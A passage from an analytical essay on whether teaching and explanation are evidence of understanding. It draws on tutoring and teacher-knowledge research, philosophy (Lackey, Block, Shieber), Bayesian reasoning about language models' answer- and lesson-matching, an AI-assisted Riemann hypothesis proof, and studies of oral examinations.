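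The most useful result comes from an earlier experiment by Roscoe and Chi, in which undergraduates studied a text about the human eye and then either taught another student face to face or recorded a video lesson. Both groups mainly paraphrased the text, but those with a live student did more knowledge-building and did better on a later test. The students being taught asked 88 deep questions, which called for a meaningful inference, and 152 shallow ones, which did not. The tutors gave deep answers to 41% of the deep questions and 14% of the shallow ones. They also commented on their own understanding, for instance by admitting they weren't sure what something meant, in reply to 48% of the deep questions and 21% of the shallow ones. Some of this difference may arise because good tutors prompt better questions, but what tutors show of their understanding still seems to depend heavily on what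 learners ask.

Knowledge-telling is poor evidence that a tutor doesn't understand. A tutor who is asked for a definition and gives one has fully answered the question. On a test made up of such questions, tutors would recite whether or not they understood the material.

Knowledge-building is also different from adapting to a learner. A student alone with a textbook can build knowledge by explaining each step to herself, and a tutor who has understood fractions for years can diagnose the pupil's 2/5 without learning anything new. But when a tutor notices halfway through an explanation that it is incoherent and fixes it, the fix is hard to attribute to recitation.

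### Knowing how pupils go wrong

VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton of how tutors taught young children to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough help to take the next step. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and asking the child to copy it, an approach that Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". Those three tutors could evidently do the puzzle, but they didn't understand how a child learns to do it.

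In *Those Who Understand*, Shulman (1986) called knowledge of how to teach a particular school subject "pedagogical content knowledge". He thought the people who tested teachers had overlooked it in two opposite ways. An 1875 California examination for elementary teachers gave only 50 of its 1,000 points to the theory and practice of teaching, and most of the rest to school subjects. In the 1980s, one American state proposed to evaluate teachers on planning, management, cultural awareness and similar categories, but not on the subject they taught.

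Pedagogical content knowledge lies between these. It consists of knowing the most useful ways to present a topic, such as analogies, examples and demonstrations, and knowing what makes the topic easy or hard, including the misconceptions that pupils of different ages bring to it and what tends to correct them. Shulman imagined an examination that would ask, for instance, how children approaching adolescence are likely to misunderstand photosynthesis and how a teacher might help them. He expected it to distinguish biology teachers from people who had only majored in biology. Similarly, a person may see exactly why 1/2 + 1/3 is 5/6 without realizing that a child could be counting shaded parts, or that a strip of paper is easier to cut into thirds than a circle.

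Shulman ends by agreeing with Aristotle that the ultimate test of understanding is "the ability to transform one's knowledge into teaching". He notes that "doctor" originally meant teacher, and that candidates in medieval universities proved their mastery by lecturing on a thesis and defending it against opponents. But his own examination gives us reason not to take the claim literally, because a biology major who understands photosynthesis could fail it, and a candidate who had memorised a list of common misconceptions and their remedies could pass.

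Some of what teachers need to know nevertheless belongs to the subject itself. Working out whether the pupil's shortcut for fractions always works is mathematics, even if few people other than teachers have to do it. The boundary between knowing the subject and knowing how to teach it is hard to draw. Loewenberg Ball, Thames and Phelps (2008) built on Shulman's idea in *Content Knowledge for Teaching* and judged that it had needed more theoretical development. The useful questions for judging a teacher's understanding are those whose answers have to be worked out from the subject.

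### The creationist teacher

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a fictional teacher whose case seems to show that teaching does not depend on understanding. Stella teaches fourth grade and is a devout creationist. She recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution but rejects evolution on faith. She still thinks it is her duty to teach what the evidence supports, so she consults reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, which they believe.

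Lackey used the case to argue against the view that speakers can pass on only knowledge they have themselves. Zimmerman (2008), in a review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, agrees that listeners can learn a fact from someone who doesn't believe it, if what the speaker says is reliable. One reply is that somebody earlier in the chain, such as whoever wrote Stella's books, did know. Carter and Nickel answer with a story in which a religious physicist unexpectedly observes a particle whose existence would refute a tenet of her faith. Two equally religious colleagues repeat the experiment and approve the paper, and Stella teaches the result. The pupils seem to learn that the particle exists, although nobody before them in the chain believed it.

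None of this settles whether Stella understands evolution. In Lackey's version, she makes a true statement from good notes, which she could do by reciting. No student asks her a question that could test her understanding, such as why there are still apes.

Carter and Gordon (2016), in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, use a harder version of the case, in which Stella is a professor who reads the journals and teaches graduate seminars. Her colleagues admire her sense of how the theory holds together. Carter and Gordon deny that she understands evolution, though they admit that it is tempting to say she does. Using an earlier version of Hills's list of abilities, they argue that Stella can follow and give explanations but doesn't draw the right conclusions. She infers a creator from the facts about living humans. When she applies the theory to a new case, she learns only what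 is true according to the theory, and still believes the opposite. They credit her with "intelligibility", which means seeing how the parts of an account fit together, whether or not the account is true.

Dellsén defends the opposite view in *Understanding without Justification or Belief*. He uses L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing something (being disposed to feel that it is true) and accepting it (adopting a policy of treating it as given for some purpose). A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she works on the case, without believing it. Dellsén imagines Carrie, a leading string theorist in a world where string theory is true. She can use the theory to explain physical phenomena as well as any believer, but she doesn't believe it because she doubts its methods. Dellsén thinks she plainly understands the physics, and would even if she believed the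 theory was false. Park (2018), in *Understanding without Justification and Belief?*, objects that on this view we could infer nothing about the world from what we understand.

Park's objection matters if understanding is supposed to give a person a true picture of the world, but it matters less for judging Stella's teaching. If a student asks her where to look for a fossil halfway between fish and four-legged animals, she can reason that, according to the theory, it should lie in rocks younger than the first fish and older than the first four-legged animals. Carter and Gordon contrast her with a teacher who has memorised a textbook. That teacher could answer only if the book covered the question. If understanding requires belief, Stella lacks it by definition, and her teaching can't show otherwise. But she grasps the theory in a way the memoriser doesn't, and a test by teaching is meant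 to detect that grasp.

The case therefore shows teaching without belief. A case of good teaching without understanding would need a teacher who handles unfamiliar questions as well as the professor does but grasps no more than the memoriser. Searle's man in the Chinese Room is closer to that description than Stella is. The difference between belief and grasp also matters for language models, because it is disputed whether they have beliefs. If Dellsén is right, researchers can test what a model can work out from a theory without first settling that dispute.

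### What belongs to understanding and what to manner

We can sort the features of good teaching by whether they would carry over to another subject. Someone who is warm and patient when teaching fractions will probably be warm and patient when teaching French verbs, but the ability to see why a pupil wrote 2/5 won't help with the verbs. Warmth and patience are therefore almost no evidence that the teacher understands the solution, although they may determine whether an anxious pupil keeps trying.

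Clarity is mostly manner too, since short sentences and a steady pace can make even a false explanation easy to follow. The order of the steps is a partial exception. A teacher who explains common denominators before adding numerators may have seen that the addition depends on a common denominator, but may also have copied the order from a good lesson. Knowing which mistakes are common at a given age is specific to the subject, so it isn't manner, but a teacher can memorize a list of them.

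A feature of teaching bears on understanding when it requires the teacher to reason from why the solution works. This includes picking the fact that answers an unexpected question, reconstructing the method behind an unfamiliar answer, choosing a check that a wrong method would fail, and noticing a fault in one's own explanation. If a tutoring test adds marks for these skills to marks for manner, a tutor can score highly on manner alone. For example, a tutor who praises a pupil's shortcut for fractions and calls it a general rule may be kind and clear, but has not noticed that the shortcut sometimes fails.

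## When a performance counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Tutors who don't understand the sum 2/3 + 1/6 would rarely see that a pupil's shortcut for fractions will fail on it, so seeing this is evidence that a tutor understands. Praising the pupil's effort is weak evidence at best, because anyone could do it. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is by dividing the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the rival is true.

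Suppose a pupil answers a true-or-false question correctly. She was certain to get it right if she knows the material and had a probability of one half if she was guessing, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The probability that she knows the material also depends on the prior, which is how probable it was before she answered. If her teacher thought knowing and guessing equally likely, the prior odds were 1 to 1. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives 2 to 1, or a probability of two thirds. Correct answers to ten different questions would bring the odds to 1,024 to 1. Ten correct answers to the same question would leave them at 2 to 1, because a guesser who repeats a correct first guess gets all ten right.

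### Three hypotheses about a model

Suppose a language model answers 5/6 when asked for 1/2 + 1/3. It may understand the solution, or it may be answer-matching or lesson-matching. In lesson-matching, the model has stored good explanations as well as the answer. In this example, the prior probability is 0.4 for understanding and 0.3 for each of the others. These priors and the figures in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

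| Observation | Probability if it understands | Probability if it matches answers | Probability if it matches lessons | Probability of understanding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Good explanation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| Correct diagnosis of an unfamiliar error | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

To update, we multiply each hypothesis's current probability by the probability it gives the observation, then divide the three results by their total so that they add up to 1. The correct answer changes nothing, because all three hypotheses give it a probability of 0.9. The good explanation gives 0.32, 0.03 and 0.24, which total 0.59, so the probability of understanding becomes 0.32/0.59, or about 0.54. Answer-matching falls from 0.30 to 0.05, but lesson-matching rises from 0.30 to 0.41, because a model that has stored a good explanation is as likely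 to give one as a model that understands.

The model then correctly diagnoses an error that is unlikely to appear in any textbook. A model that understands is 4.7 times as likely to do this as one that matches lessons, and the probability of understanding rises to 0.86. Most of the increase comes from the diagnosis, which would have raised the probability from 0.40 to 0.82 even without the explanation. If the model had explained well and then failed the diagnosis, the probability of understanding would have dropped from 0.54 to 0.29.

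The result also depends on the priors. Someone who gives understanding a prior of only 0.1, and splits the rest equally among the other explanations, ends at about 0.5 after the same three observations. Someone persuaded by Searle that running a program is never enough for understanding starts at zero and stays there, because updating multiplies the prior.

The calculation assumes that the observations are independent given each hypothesis, so that among models that match lessons, those that explain well are no better at diagnosis than the rest. This could easily be false. As with NFER's example, a model that has stored the remedy for a mistake has probably stored the mistake too. If lesson-matching models that explain well also diagnose the error half the time, instead of 15%, the final probability of understanding is 0.65. If they diagnose it as often as models that understand, the probability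 is 0.57, and the diagnosis has added almost nothing.

The same problem affects repeated tests. Three independent diagnoses would multiply the odds of understanding over lesson-matching by about 100. But if all three errors come from one published list, the second and third diagnoses add little evidence. Diagnosing a few very different errors is therefore better evidence than diagnosing many similar ones.

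### The argument in three premises

The argument from good teaching to understanding has three premises:

1. The score reflects how well the model taught.
2. Good teaching is much likelier from a system that understands the solution than from one that matches answers or lessons.
3. What the test detects is understanding in a sense worth having.

If all three are true, a high score is good evidence that the model understands. In the table, we assumed the first by treating "good explanation" as something we can observe directly. But a grader has to decide what is good, and may be swayed by a friendly tone. In a student-gain test, the student may improve only because the teacher model gave away the answers (answer leakage).

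The second premise is a claim about likelihood ratios, so whether it is true can depend on the task. In the table, it is false for explanations, where the likelihood ratio of understanding to lesson-matching is 1, and true for unfamiliar errors. It can also be true of people but not of models. Few people could memorise enough lessons to pass a long oral examination, and a model may make mistakes that no person who explained the solution as well would make.

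Someone can accept the first two premises and reject the third. Searle would say that the test detects a good simulation. But a school choosing a tutor only wants to know whether the model can respond well when a pupil makes a mistake that no textbook mentions. A model that can work out its reply from why the solution works has an ability the school needs, whether or not it has beliefs.

### Whether the score measures the teaching

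The first premise concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can check directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with it. Of 46,114 papers from leading conference proceedings up to 2024, 445 introduced a suitable benchmark, and 29 experts examined those.

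Of these papers, 78.2% defined the quality they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured that quality, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers' judgements were somewhat uncertain, since when two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The review did not cover benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference.

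Bean and colleagues work through GSM8K, the source of the problem about Janet's ducks, as an example. The benchmark is meant to measure reasoning, but a model can also fail it for lack of reading comprehension or arithmetic. They conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of performance on school maths, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about treating a high score as a sign of general logical reasoning.

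A tutoring test covers even more abilities, since the score can depend on fluent English, patience, knowledge of common mistakes and a grasp of the solution. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such components separately. When a quality is hard to define, they also suggest saying what does not count as an example of it, such as repeating memorised answers in the case of reasoning. A teaching test could likewise state that reciting a stored lesson is not teaching, though graders would then need a way to recognise a stored lesson.

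Two standard checks compare scores on different tests. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same trait, and discriminant validity if they do not simply follow scores on tests of a different trait. A model's score for tutoring in fractions should rise and fall with its success on unfamiliar fraction problems, and much less with its patience in French lessons. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies versions of both checks to 56 benchmarks. Agreement between two tests can mislead when the same memorized material helps with both, so the fraction problems would have to be new.

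### A machine with every reply stored

The most extreme objection to the second premise is based on a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A judge and the machine exchange typed messages for an hour. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing all those in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

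Block's machine replies sensibly to anything, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. A similar team could list every possible hour-long lesson on adding fractions and build a machine that teaches from the list. Its questions would bring out that a pupil was thinking of penalties, and it would then set a sum that exposed the faulty shortcut. Its lessons would match those of a tutor who understands so perfectly that every likelihood ratio between the two would be 1.

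Block disputes that a machine that can do all this is intelligent by definition. We already judge ability partly by how someone produces a performance. In his example, a man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but nobody who learned his method would call him a brilliant player.

Block considers the objection that his machine is impossibly large. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly. That is a fair reply to a definition, but it matters much less for evidence,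 which depends on how probable the performance is from systems that could exist.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated how long a conversation a memorizing machine could handle. He assumed speech at 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information per word, or about 17 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If the whole universe were storage, with one bit in every cube one Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres) on a side, the machine's table of stored responses would cover 37 seconds. A universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the machine reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. With more realistic storage, a machine a mile in radius could handle less than 6 seconds.

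By the same formula, a lookup table the size of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could cover about two and a half seconds of conversation, assuming 16 bits for each of its 280 billion parameters. A model that tutors sensibly for an hour, whatever the pupil says, is therefore not looking up whole conversations. Shieber accepts that passing such a test does not logically entail intelligence, but argues that the test can still show that the further conditions objectors demand are met.

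The calculation rules out a pure table but not a system that stores a lot and generalises a little. Block suggests that a machine meant to do only as well as most people might combine a small number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks". He takes the tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. If a message mentioned a father, the program might ask what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. A tutor can do something similar by asking "How did you get that?" after every mistake, which is good teaching but requires no knowledge of fractions.

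Producing an answer that isn't stored doesn't prove understanding either. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so doesn't include 13 × 12. A pupil who knows the table and has also learned column multiplication can find 156, and any other product, without knowing why one carries digits. Shieber's calculation shows that a model must have methods of some kind, but not whether it understands why they work.

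How much a given performance depends on stored text is hard to measure. Researchers can train a model with and without a particular text and compare the results, but *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) notes that such studies typically use small models and datasets. Until someone can do this for large models, figures like the 0.15 in the table remain guesses. That guess should be higher for fractions, which thousands of books explain, than for a subject few people have written about.

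### Proofs that nobody had stored

New mathematical results are the clearest case of a correct answer without answer-matching. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released the proof without an explanatory paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day.

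Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had published one. A correct answer to 1/2 + 1/3 is equally likely under all three hypotheses, but a correct proof of an open problem is nearly impossible for a system that only matches stored answers or lessons. Finding the proof is therefore much stronger evidence of understanding than explaining how to add fractions.

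Another rival explanation takes their place, which is that a system might find a proof without grasping why the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede observe in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that for most of history, proving a theorem required grasping the ideas that make it true. But a machine can check a formal proof even if no one can understand it. Although a system could in principle try steps blindly and keep those that Lean accepted, it would face the same explosion of possibilities as Block's table. Claude must therefore have been able to tell promising steps from unpromising ones. This is a substantial ability, but a system could have it at each step and still lack a view of the whole argument.

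*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a more controlled test, the First Proof project. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but whose solutions had never appeared online. Four AI systems attempted them, and experts refereed the results for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. The systems had no stored write-up of these arguments to draw on, although they had certainly stored many of the techniques.

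Teaching the Riemann proof would add explanation that the Lean code lacks. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said soon after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A teacher would have to pick out the few ideas the proof depends on, say what goes wrong without them and show where else they apply. These are the abilities on Hills's list. The length of the code doesn't show that Claude lacks them. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alpöge's guess about the material in the proof: "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

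A good explanation of the new proof would also be stronger evidence of understanding than a good explanation of fractions. In the table, a lesson-matching model has a 0.8 probability of explaining fractions well, because good explanations of fractions are widely available. Nobody has yet written a good explanation of the new proof, so the model's probability of producing one might be 0.1, which would raise the likelihood ratio from 1 to 8. This advantage will last only until mathematicians publish explanations and developers train new models on them.

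Tao finds that current AI systems, when writing up proofs, very often dwell on trivialities and pass quickly over the most novel parts of an argument, or even obscure them. This gives some reason to doubt that they understand the proofs. Lesson-matching would produce the same pattern, since stored explanations cover the routine steps and not the new ones. But a system that understood the proof and had learned a poor style might write the same way. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that separate AI proofs resemble one another in what they cite nearly twice as closely as they resemble human proofs. This difference from human mathematicians does not show a lack of understanding.

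Tao also warns against the opposite fault, a proof written so smoothly that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers can tell where to slow down. A grader who rewards smooth writing could therefore give the highest marks to an explanation that is hard to learn from. The grader would learn more by asking the model which step is hardest and why the obvious approach fails there.

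Mathematicians have a practical reason to ask such questions. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute will not award its $1 million prize for the problem until mathematicians understand the proof. They could check some of a model's teaching with Lean. If, according to the model's explanation, the proof depends on only a few ideas and the rest is padding, they can ask the model to write the shorter proof and test it in Lean.

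## What explaining and teaching reveal about people

The premise that someone who understands a subject is much more likely to teach it well is easiest to believe about people. Teachers and examiners have relied on it for centuries, but researchers have often found a weaker connection between teaching and knowledge than this reliance suggests.

### Whether teachers who know more teach better

Hill, Rowan and Ball (2005), in *Effects of Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge for Teaching on Student Achievement*, followed 1,190 first graders and 1,773 third graders in 115 American schools for a year. The pupils' 334 first-grade and 365 third-grade teachers answered up to 30 multiple-choice questions about the mathematics they use at work. Some were ordinary questions, such as the value of x in 10ˣ = 1. Others dealt with problems that few people except teachers meet, such as judging whether each of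 three ways of multiplying 35 by 25 would work for any two whole numbers.

Pupils gained about 2.25 points more on a mathematics test for each standard deviation by which their teacher's score was higher. (About two thirds of people usually fall within one standard deviation of the average.) The average gain over the year was 58 points in first grade and 39 in third, so the difference amounts to between half and two thirds of a month's progress. Teachers' scores on a similar test of knowledge about teaching reading did not significantly predict the gains in mathematics, so general cleverness or teaching skill is unlikely to explain the whole result.

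In first grade, nearly all of the effect came from the least knowledgeable fifth of teachers, whose pupils gained almost 10 points less than pupils of the most knowledgeable tenth. Above that lowest fifth, Hill and colleagues found little systematic relation between teachers' knowledge and pupils' gains.

Baumert and colleagues (2010) found a larger effect among older pupils. They studied 4,353 German tenth graders in 194 classes, whose 181 teachers took two written tests lasting about two hours in total. One test covered school mathematics in depth and required arguments or proofs. The other tested pedagogical content knowledge by having teachers find several solutions to a problem, predict pupils' errors and suggest ways to explain a point.

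When the teachers of two comparable classes scored two standard deviations apart on the test of pedagogical content knowledge, the classes' average results at the end of the year differed by 0.46 standard deviations, or 0.33 after adjusting for the type of school. The average pupil improved by only 0.35 standard deviations that year. Teachers' knowledge of mathematics itself predicted results less well. Teachers who knew more mathematics set work closer to the level of the tenth-grade curriculum, but they did not set more demanding problems, and their pupils did not report getting more help.

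Teachers who know more may also be more motivated, or may end up with pupils who would have done well anyway. *The Impact of Teacher Subject Knowledge on Student Achievement* (Metzler and Woessmann, 2010) addresses this problem by comparing each pupil's results in mathematics and reading, using data from Peru, where both pupils and teachers had taken tests in the two subjects. The main sample was 4,302 sixth graders who had one teacher for both subjects and whose school had only one sixth-grade class. The teacher's energy and the pupil's home life are the same in both subjects, so they cancel out when one result is subtracted from the other. The comparison therefore tests whether pupils do relatively better in the subject their teacher knows relatively better.

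They did, but only slightly. One standard deviation of teacher knowledge raised pupils' scores by 0.047 standard deviations. This figure is too low, because the teachers' tests were imperfect and subtracting one imperfect score from another magnifies the error. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences. It was 0.74 for the mathematics test and 0.64 for the reading test, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.424. The reliability of the difference between them is therefore

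(0.74 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.424) / (2 − 2 × 0.424) ≈ 0.46,

and dividing 0.047 by 0.46 gives an effect of about 0.10. In the version they published in a journal, Metzler and Woessmann (2012) put the effect at 0.09 for mathematics and found mostly no significant effect for reading.

*Understanding Misconceptions* (Sadler and Sonnert, 2016) describes for teachers a 2013 study by Philip Sadler and colleagues that looked at single ideas in science instead of whole subjects. The researchers gave the same 20 multiple-choice questions to 181 American middle-school teachers and 9,556 of their pupils. The teachers also had to predict the pupils' most common wrong answer to each question. A sample question asks what has happened to the wax of a candle that has burned away. The right answer, that it had turned into invisible gases, was chosen by 17% of pupils, while 59% thought it had all melted and dripped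 to the bottom of the holder.

Twelve of the 20 questions had a dominant wrong answer like this one. On those questions, where pupils already held a firm but false belief, a teacher who knew only the science did hardly better than one who didn't know it. Pupils improved over the year by 0.37 standard deviations if their teacher got the question wrong, by 0.40 if the teacher got it right but failed to predict the common mistake, and by 0.56 if the teacher got it right and predicted the mistake. On the other eight questions, the teacher's knowledge of the right answer made a large difference by itself. Pupils gained 0.77 standard deviations if their teacher knew the answer and 0.31 if not.

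The teachers in this study had volunteered, so they may not be typical. Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers' Subject Matter Knowledge*, found a similar pattern among nearly 80 high-school biology teachers and their 2,749 pupils. Pupils were more likely to answer a question correctly at the end of the year if their teacher could answer it, and more likely still if the teacher could predict the most common mistake.

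### From pupils' gains back to the teacher

These studies use what teachers know to predict what their pupils learn, but a student-gain test requires inferring the teacher's knowledge from the pupils' improvement.

The German results allow a rough estimate of how much such an inference is worth. Suppose all we know about a teacher is that her class did better than average for its type of school, given where the pupils started. If teachers' knowledge and classes' results both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the probability that her knowledge is also above average is

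1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The figures that Baumert and colleagues report imply a correlation of about 0.47 for pedagogical content knowledge and about 0.27 for knowledge of mathematics. The corresponding probabilities are about 66% and 59%, which give likelihood ratios of 1.9 and 1.4. Even the higher ratio is slightly weaker evidence than one correct answer to a true-or-false question. For a single pupil in Peru, an effect of 0.09 gives a ratio of only 1.1.

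These ratios are so low mainly because pupils' progress depends on much besides the teacher. Hill and colleagues found that differences between teachers in the same school accounted for about 8% of the variation in first graders' gains and 2% in third graders', though errors in the pupils' tests probably made both figures too small. Nearly all the teachers in these studies also knew a good deal about their subject, which makes the comparison harder. Good results would be far stronger evidence against the hypothesis that a teacher could not do the mathematics at all. We want to know something closer to this about a language model, but these studies included few teachers, if any, who could not do the mathematics.

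Teachers' predictions of pupils' mistakes were better evidence of the teachers' own knowledge than their pupils' gains were. In Sadler and Sonnert's data on the 12 questions with a dominant wrong answer, teachers who knew the right answer predicted the common mistake 49% of the time, compared with 11% for teachers who got the question wrong, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Part of the difference is built into the test, since most teachers who got a question wrong had chosen the common mistake as the right answer and so could not also name it as the mistake. But a gap in understanding would show up the same way in a lesson, where a teacher who shares a pupil's misconception can't correct it.

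Failing to predict the mistake was much weaker evidence that a teacher didn't know the right answer. Teachers who didn't know it failed 89% of the time, but those who did also failed about half the time.

### Benny's rules

Asking people for their reasons can expose a lack of understanding that correct answers hide. The best-known example is Benny, the twelve-year-old in Erlwanger's *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (1973). His American sixth-grade class used Individually Prescribed Instruction, a programme in which pupils worked through printed exercises alone, at their own speed. An aide marked their work against an answer key, and they moved on once they scored 80%. Benny had completed more units than most of the class, and his teacher thought he was one of her best pupils in mathematics.

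Erlwanger was visiting the class to help pupils who were struggling, and Benny did not seem to be one of them. But Benny told him that 2/10 written as a decimal is 1.2. He added the top and bottom of the fraction and then put in a decimal point. This method turned 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4 all into 1.5, and it didn't bother him that different fractions gave the same answer. He also thought that 2 + 0.8 was 1.0, and said that there were a hundred different kinds of rules for fractions.

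Benny could pass the tests partly because many of his rules gave correct answers to the exercises he met. For example, he correctly worked out that 8 × 0.4 is 3.2 and that 3/10 + 4/10 is 7/10. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the accepted answers and changed his own to fit. The answer key listed only one form of each answer, so if it gave 1/2, the aide would mark 2/4 wrong. Benny knew that these were equal, so he concluded that his wrong answers were also correct, but in a different form. He agreed that finding the accepted answer was like a game, and called it "a wild goose chase".

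This is answer-matching in a person, although Benny relied more on patterns in the exercises than on remembered answers. Asked for 0.7 × 0.5, he gave 0.35 and explained that each number had one digit after its point, so the answer needed two. Ordinary textbooks teach this rule, and a grader who heard only that explanation would probably have accepted it. But Benny gave the same reason when he answered 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4. His second answer showed that he did not know why the rule works for multiplication, since anyone who did would see that it doesn't apply to addition.

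Benny was confident and consistent, and he did not change his answers under pressure. A listener who judged explanations by those qualities would have concluded that he understood. His misunderstanding persisted even after Erlwanger worked with him twice a week for eight weeks. In an interview five weeks later, Benny could now write 29/10 and 8/100 as decimals and accepted that 3/10 + 4/10 was 0.7, but he still thought that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07. He began to doubt his rules only when they conflicted with something he could check. His height and a friend's, 157.5 cm and 145.5 cm, added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule for decimals gave 30.30.

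Benny was one of the six cases that made up Erlwanger's dissertation, according to Leatham (2014). His case shows that a pupil can pass tests for years without understanding, but one case can't establish how common this is.

Trying to explain something can also show people that they don't understand it. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) reported twelve studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. In the first, 16 graduate students at Yale rated how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and other groups of students showed similar drops. The illusion was much weaker when people judged their knowledge of facts, of procedures such as baking biscuits, or of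 film plots. People who have baked biscuits know whether they can do it, but they can use a zip every day and have little reason to notice that they can't explain what holds it shut.

Their results show a fall in people's confidence in their own understanding, which doesn't measure how good their explanations were. But the results suggest why asking people to explain something helps them notice gaps in their understanding. Most of us have never memorised an account of how a lock works, so we have to construct one when asked, and the missing parts become obvious. Someone who had memorised an encyclopedia's account could recite it without noticing anything missing.

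### How far to trust an oral examination

Erlwanger's interviews were much like oral examinations, but he had weeks to conduct them and did not have to give a mark. Ordinary examiners have perhaps half an hour, and their marks can be very unreliable. The National Board of Medical Examiners, which tests American doctors, used to examine candidates orally at a patient's bedside. John Hubbard, who led the board, reported that in about 10,000 of these examinations over three years, the marks of two independent examiners correlated at less than 0.25. The board abandoned the examination in the 1960s.

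Averaging the marks of several examinations makes them more reliable. If one has a reliability of 0.25, the average of k independent ones has a reliability of

0.25k / (1 + 0.25(k − 1)),

so it would take twelve to reach 0.8, a level that many testing experts regard as acceptable for important decisions. Examiners can do better than this by asking every candidate comparable questions and agreeing beforehand on what counts as a good answer. But fixed questions also make it easier to prepare a speech, and they give up some of the freedom to follow an odd answer that let Erlwanger find Benny's rules.

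A reliable mark can still measure something other than understanding. In 1991 Pamela Rowland-Morin and colleagues reported that how surgery students communicated influenced their marks in oral examinations. Mark Huxham and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions either aloud or in writing, and the students who spoke got significantly better marks. The difference doesn't show whether speaking let them show understanding they would have struggled to put on paper, or whether the examiners helped them along or marked them more generously.

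Oral exams have become more attractive since students began submitting coursework written by chatbots. Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos, who teach at New York University, noticed that some students who had submitted polished work could not explain basic choices in it after a couple of follow-up questions. In late 2025 they had an AI voice agent examine all 36 students in a course, asking each about their own project and then about a case from the course. About 70% of the students who responded to a survey agreed that the exam tested their actual understanding, though most found it more stressful than a written one. The students' opinion does not establish that the exam was valid, but the follow-up questions did show which students had not thought through their work.

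### Lecturers who seem to know

In 1970s California, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly tested whether a lecturer could impress an educated audience without knowing anything about his subject. They hired an actor and coached him to lecture on game theory in the education of doctors, using material he had learned from a popular science article. They told him to fill the lecture and the discussion after it with double talk, invented words and contradictions, delivered with warmth and humour. They introduced him to the audience as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour.

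The paper they published in 1973 describes three audiences, 55 people in all. Eleven psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers who trained others heard the lecture in person, and two further groups of 11 and 33 saw it on video. All three groups gave mostly favourable answers to a questionnaire about it, and one respondent claimed to have read Dr Fox's publications. The study had no comparison lecture and did not test what anyone had learned, so it can't show how much difference real knowledge would have made. But the actor answered questions for half an hour without being found out. Follow-up questions reliably expose a memorised speech only if the people asking them know enough to recognise a bad answer.

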